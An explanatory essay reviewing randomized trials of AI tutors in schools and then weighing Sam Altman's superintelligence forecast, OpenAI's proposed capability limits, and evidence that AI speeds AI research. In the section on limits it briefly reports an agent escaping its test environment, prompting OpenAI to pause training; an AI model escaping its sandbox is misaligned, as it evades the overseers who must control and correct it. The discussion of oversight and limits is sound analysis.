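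*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi (2025), reports a trial of an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a math question wrong, the platform opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted before the pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with tiny edits, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

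Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after receiving only a written hint. The advantage over hints is solid, but the advantage over human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial tested an AI working with a qualified teacher, which costs considerably more than a chatbot.

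The tutoring modes in ordinary chatbots have also done well in some trials. Walker and colleagues summarize an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone, run by Google and a partner, in which teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their math lessons. Among the 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, those with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than those with standard lessons. In a smaller trial of ChatGPT's study mode with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan, those who used it scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than classmates who got peer feedback or no extra help.

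#### A tutor that seems to have lowered grades

The University of Maryland built its own AI assistant and asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In a fall 2025 trial covering 2,379 undergraduates, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their classes. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) compared classes in the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor, and participation in the university's online learning system was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

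The students were undergraduates, not children, and 30 professors is a small number to randomize, so the exact size of the loss may not hold elsewhere. But the university had built the tool and had no obvious reason to want this result. The provost who ordered the test co-wrote the paper.

#### Why the Arizona study can't show cause

Liu also studied Goblins, which schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered to 6,000 middle school pupils in 2025–26. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

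Teachers decided which pupils would get problems, and pupils decided how many to finish, so heavy and light use weren't randomly assigned. A pupil who reliably finishes extra math problems is likely to be more motivated than one who doesn't, and might have scored higher even without Goblins. Researchers can match pupils on earlier test scores, but not easily on motivation. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomized trial.

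### What the effects mean for one student

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.07 SD, the midpoint of the Tennessee estimates, would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, past about three classmates in a class of 100. The 0.37 SD loss at Maryland would move the same student down to about the 36th percentile.

| Result | Effect in SD | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low, all assigned pupils, one year | +0.07 | 53rd |
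| Oreopoulos and Low, full year of participation | +0.14 | 56th |
| Goblins, regular users (cause not shown) | +0.11 | 54th |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone, eight weeks | +0.26 | 60th |
| Human tutoring, average across many trials | about +0.3 | 62nd |
| Liu and colleagues, classes in the same course | −0.37 | 36th |

The comparison is rough because the Tennessee pupils started well below the middle and a professor's grades are not equivalent to standardized test scores. Still, the gain in Khanmigo's trial, the longest of any AI tutor in American schools, was about a quarter of the average gain from human tutoring, and Khanmigo itself may have contributed little of it.

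### Why the results differ so much

StudentBench tested adults who had accepted an invitation to a paid study, and it excluded sessions that showed low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs. Those choices make sense for measuring how well a tutor can teach someone who is trying. A remedial math class in Tennessee can't exclude pupils for low effort, which is part of the problem the class is meant to address.

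Human supervision helped as well. The British tutors most often edited LearnLM's messages to change the pacing, because its repeated probing questions exasperated pupils. One tutor said the typical child had found the answer and wanted to know, "Can I go now?" In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives and led class discussions. So far, these trials support Manton Reece's prediction that AI would need parents and teachers to guide it.

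The evidence is less clear on whether tutors should withhold answers. Walker and colleagues describe a trial with about 1,000 Turkish high school pupils, in which those who practiced with an unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided the harm. But in a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. Perhaps students can learn a lot from a good answer if they want to understand it, but just copy it if they want to finish. Bored pupils are therefore hard to design for, because they may learn nothing from a tutor that gives answers and will ignore one that withholds them.

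The studies differ most in whether students engaged with the tutor. StudentBench gave people an hour with little else to do, and Eedi's chat opened automatically after a mistake. For most of the Tennessee trial, pupils who were stuck had to ask for help, and could just as easily guess again. At Maryland, students with the tutor did less of the rest of the coursework. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced learning activities that were already working.

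### Can better design get pupils to use a tutor?

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, predicted in 2023 that AI would transform education. Oreopoulos and Low report that three years after the launch of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, the organization's leaders acknowledged that it had been "a non-event" for most students. Pupils made little use of it and often struggled to come up with the questions a conversational tutor needs. A child who is lost in fractions, for example, may not be able to say which part is confusing.

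After the Tennessee results came out, Khan told Chalkbeat that they highlighted "how much motivation matters". In a blog post, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he blamed pupils' habits around asking for help and an interface that waited for them to ask, not Khanmigo's abilities. He also argued for focusing on the 0.14 SD figure, because many pupils had left the program and 14 of the 18 schools were using rival software with the comparison group. Both are fair points in favor of Khan Academy as a whole, but they barely support Khanmigo, because the 0.14 SD includes the effect of all the ordinary practice.

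Khan's remedy is a redesign that all of Khan Academy's partner districts are due to use this school year. Khanmigo now appears automatically when a pupil gets a problem wrong and offers to work through it. Khan also told Barshay that he plans to give pupils credit for redoing a problem with its help.

Some evidence suggests that AI tutors could help children learn. Udeshi and colleagues at Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months. Pupils who had used it became 10% more likely to get the next question right on their own, and their active engagement in chats rose by 14%. However, these figures cover only pupils who had started a chat, which most pupils rarely did. The team also found that whenever it made Khanmigo better at withholding answers, pupils soon found new ways to get them.

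The evidence about use is more direct for Goblins. Half of the Arizona pupils reached two problems a week, which is a lot for educational software. Liu thinks it helped that pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. But only 6% of the pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

The most effective way to raise use may be to put a person in charge of it. Khan Academy reports a randomized trial with about 5,500 students in 74 Indian schools, all of which had its software. Some schools also had a staff member who made sure that students used it for about an hour a week, and their students scored 0.44 to 0.47 standard deviations higher. But Oreopoulos and Low cite an American study of a literacy program in which human tutors got pupils to use the software more, and the pupils' reading didn't improve.

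Nobody has yet published a trial of the redesigned Khanmigo. Schools can now switch it off, which should make it easy to run the comparison that the Tennessee trial lacked.

### What the wider research shows

An average of all this research should be treated with caution. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws in the work.

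The Stanford review by Walker and colleagues is more selective and includes only studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. By November 2026 it had 52, up from 20 in March. Of the 32 new studies, 28 tested tools for students, and just five of those were done in American schools. The review covers papers through June 2026, so it doesn't include the Tennessee, Maryland or StudentBench results.

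The review's main finding is that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use improves learning consistently. Meltzer (2026) put this more bluntly in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*: "Most AI tools don't help students learn." The review's findings are more favorable, since it lists quite a few tools that produced immediate gains alongside those that made no difference. Students often enjoyed working with AI even when they learned no more from it, so their enjoyment is poor evidence that a tutor works.

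Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether the gains last. They also found little on whether AI tutors will narrow the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, as some of the essay's admirers hoped. In Sierra Leone, the pupils who were already better at math gained more. At Maryland, the losses were larger among students whose parents hadn't been to college. But in a five-month programming course for 770 Taiwanese high school students, all of whom had the same AI tutor, letting an AI system choose the order of the practice problems raised scores by 0.15 SD. Beginners and students at lower-ranked schools benefited most.

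## Superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

Altman put his boldest forecast in days, which sound precise, and then left open how many thousands of them he meant. Counting from 23 September 2024, when he published the essay, the candidates are:

| Days after the essay | Date |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 June 2027 |
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 |

By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed since the essay appeared, fewer than even one thousand, so it is too early to call Altman late. Morris pointed out in 2024 that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 just under 14, and called the phrase "pretty open-ended". Since "a few" usually means three or more, late 2032 is probably the fairest date to hold Altman to.

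### Could it turn out wrong?

It's hard to see how anyone could prove this prediction wrong. Altman wrote only that superintelligence in a few thousand days "is possible", which could be true even if it doesn't happen. If June 2038, about 5,000 days after the essay, passes without it, he can point to his next clause, "it may take longer". His only firm claim is that he is "confident we'll get there", and he gives no date for that. To refute it, someone would have to show that superintelligence can never be built.

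A testable version of the prediction would need a definition, a date and a probability. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The word "all" sets a very high bar, because an AI that beat every mathematician but wrote poor novels would fall short. People in the field usually say "nearly all", which sets a lower bar, but a forecaster would still have to list the activities, choose the human rivals and name a judge.

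Altman could then have given, for example, a 60% chance of superintelligence by 10 December 2032. Forecasters often grade such statements with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better. One score proves little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky, but a few dozen would show how much weight Altman's confidence deserves. The word "possible" can't be scored, because it fits a 5% chance as well as a 95% one.

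### What Altman has forecast since

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He added that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce, and that OpenAI was starting to aim for superintelligence. Rumors then spread that the company had secretly built AGI. In *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, Nolan (2025) reports that Altman replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told fans to cut their expectations by "100x".

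Altman's forecast about agents was roughly half right. OpenAI launched Codex and ChatGPT agent in 2025, but most of the growth in Codex's use came in 2026, so any large change in companies' output probably came later than he suggested.

In June 2025, Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, declared that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". He also gave three yearly milestones, each more hedged than the last:

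- 2025 "has seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work".
- 2026 would "likely" bring systems that come up with new insights of their own.
- 2027 "may" bring robots that can carry out real-world tasks.

These forecasts are much better than the one about superintelligence, because each has a year and something to look for. The 2026 forecast has come true, most clearly in mathematics. The 2027 forecast needs to be more specific, since factory robots have done tasks in the real world for decades and Altman presumably meant more versatile robots.

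His statements about the "singularity" are harder to follow. The word usually means the point at which AI advances too quickly for people to understand or control. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). But in an episode of *The a16z Show* released on 6 December, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026). Taken literally, these statements moved the singularity from the present into the future in under five months. Altman was no doubt using the word loosely, but that makes it too vague to use in a forecast.

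Altman was more specific in August 2026, when he spoke in TIME of having what he would call AGI by the end of the year. That forecast has a deadline of 31 December 2026, but he decides what counts as AGI.

It's less clear whether his forecast of superintelligence has moved earlier. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with two colleagues, called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, or by 2033. The essay's "few thousand days" barely changed that. Since then he has described superintelligence as much closer, going from "a few thousand days" to "close" to "the eve". But in these statements he gave no new date for superintelligence itself, and *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he told the podcast's hosts he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

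### The call for limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far the superintelligence Altman had predicted surpasses people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they described human empowerment as a reason both to keep building AI and to set that limit.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two proposed principles. One is that AI companies should agree on limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The other is that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

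This is a change from *The Gentle Singularity*. There, Altman suggested first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The new post includes a warning that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding", in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*. Altman seems to know his position has changed. On the podcast he described himself as a natural-born accelerationist, and Stanciuc reports that he called his support for a cap a regretful conclusion.

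The post is also much more cautious than the 2024 essay, in which the main danger was building too little computing power. Altman was then "confident we'll get there", whereas he and Brockman now say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Altman can believe engineers are able to build superintelligence and still think they shouldn't if it means losing control. OpenAI had already proposed an international authority and strong public oversight in 2023, so the optimistic 2024 essay, which critics took for an investor pitch, looks more like the exception.

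The limits make the forecast even harder to grade. If companies adopt them and superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2033, Altman could say that the technology was ready but people chose to wait.

#### Would the limits limit anything?

*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman had not specified where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Accounts of the podcast differ on who would set the limit. Sanders reports that Altman wanted governments to do it, while Stanciuc reports that he wanted AI companies to agree among themselves.

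Downes goes slightly too far, because OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment. But pausing after an accident is easier to justify to colleagues and investors than pausing because of a number on a chart.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers run the model through a passage and record the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the log-perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. With natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning, a log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is on average as uncertain as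 someone choosing between two equally likely options.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores OpenAI released:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 |
| Further "transformative capabilities" expected | about 0.68 to 0.7 |

This is a big improvement on "a few thousand days", because outsiders could in principle check whether a model that scores 0.69 is transformative. But perplexity has a serious gap as a basis for limits. OpenAI acknowledges that the kind of reasoning o1 does before answering doesn't lower the score, so a company could stay within the limit while making a model much better at hard problems by letting it reason for longer. The published scores also compare models with one another, while Altman wants a limit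 relative to people.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different approach in an essay published on the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Reece's summary, Amodei worries about how fast AI advances, and Altman about how much smarter than people it gets. By the time of the podcast, Altman wanted limits on both "how fast and how far".

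Amodei's rule is less ambitious, but it has a number that somebody inside the company can check on a calendar.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Both men are worried about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. This could bring superintelligence in much less than a few thousand days. In June 2025, Altman saw only a "larval version" of such self-improvement, since AI was helping researchers but not rewriting its own code unaided.

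Mathematics provides the most striking evidence that AI can now do original research. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Landymore wrote that the proof had thrown the math world into disarray. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In his October 2026 post "The Mathocalypse", Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

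Results like these make it hard to dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Much other intellectual work, such as running a hospital or judging which experiment is worth a year of work, gives slower and less clear feedback.

AI research falls somewhere in between. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful, but a rise that steep is probably real. OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its agents finish unaided rose over a similar period.

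Even so, if Claude instantly did the 26% of the work it leads and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or it could be lower, if the work Claude leads is the easy part.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration, "with substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, Anthropic made two years' progress in that year and would have made 1.2 years' progress without AI, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the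 public. The redaction had a plausible reason, because the details might help competitors, but outsiders can't check the estimate.

A speed-up of that size is significant but not explosive. Suppose that, at the old pace, superintelligence would have arrived 3,000 days after the essay was published. On 6 December 2026, 2,196 of those days remained. At 1.67 times the speed, the remaining work would take about 1,318 days, so superintelligence would arrive in July 2030 instead of December 2032. The wait would shrink to months only if the speed-up kept growing as the models improved.

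Google DeepMind was more cautious. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organizational investment.

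Less than two months later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran on its own.

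Both accounts could be true. DeepMind released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so AI's contribution may have grown. AI can also help a company release models more often without making each one a bigger advance. But the October finding should count for more until DeepMind publishes new measurements, because it was based on measurements, while the November one was an executive's assessment of his own products.

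### How long do other people expect to wait?

In November 2026 three people put dates on powerful AI, one of them twice, but each of the four forecasts is about something different.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When | Probability | Days after the essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | before 2028 | over 50%, provisionally 65% | up to about 1,200 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 | "expects" | about 1,900 to 2,300 |
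| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | before 2029 | about 20% | up to about 1,600 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | median estimate | about 5,600 to 5,900 |

Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave the earliest date, but for the least demanding milestone. His estimate, reported in Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", leaves about a one in three chance that even minimal AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027. That suggests less confidence than Altman's remark in TIME.

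Patel, who hosts a podcast on which many AI researchers appear, had until recently expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel had also argued for a year and a half that current models were less useful because they learn poorly on the job. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel's forecast changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the new forecast "a wild claim" and finds many of the objections to it compelling.

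Erdil, a researcher, gave the two forecasts with longer odds in a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Much of the gap between his date of 2040 and Patel's 2030 is because they were forecasting different things. AI could match every expert on paper years before anyone has built the robots and factories to automate all work. The two also seem to disagree about the pace of AI, since Erdil thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 unlikely.

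Altman's "few thousand days" is now fairly ordinary by these forecasters' standards, though it struck many readers as hype in 2024. Patel's date is about 2,000 days after the essay, at the early end of what Altman could have meant. Erdil's 2040 is somewhat more than 5,000 days after it, which Altman's caveat that "it may take longer" allows for.
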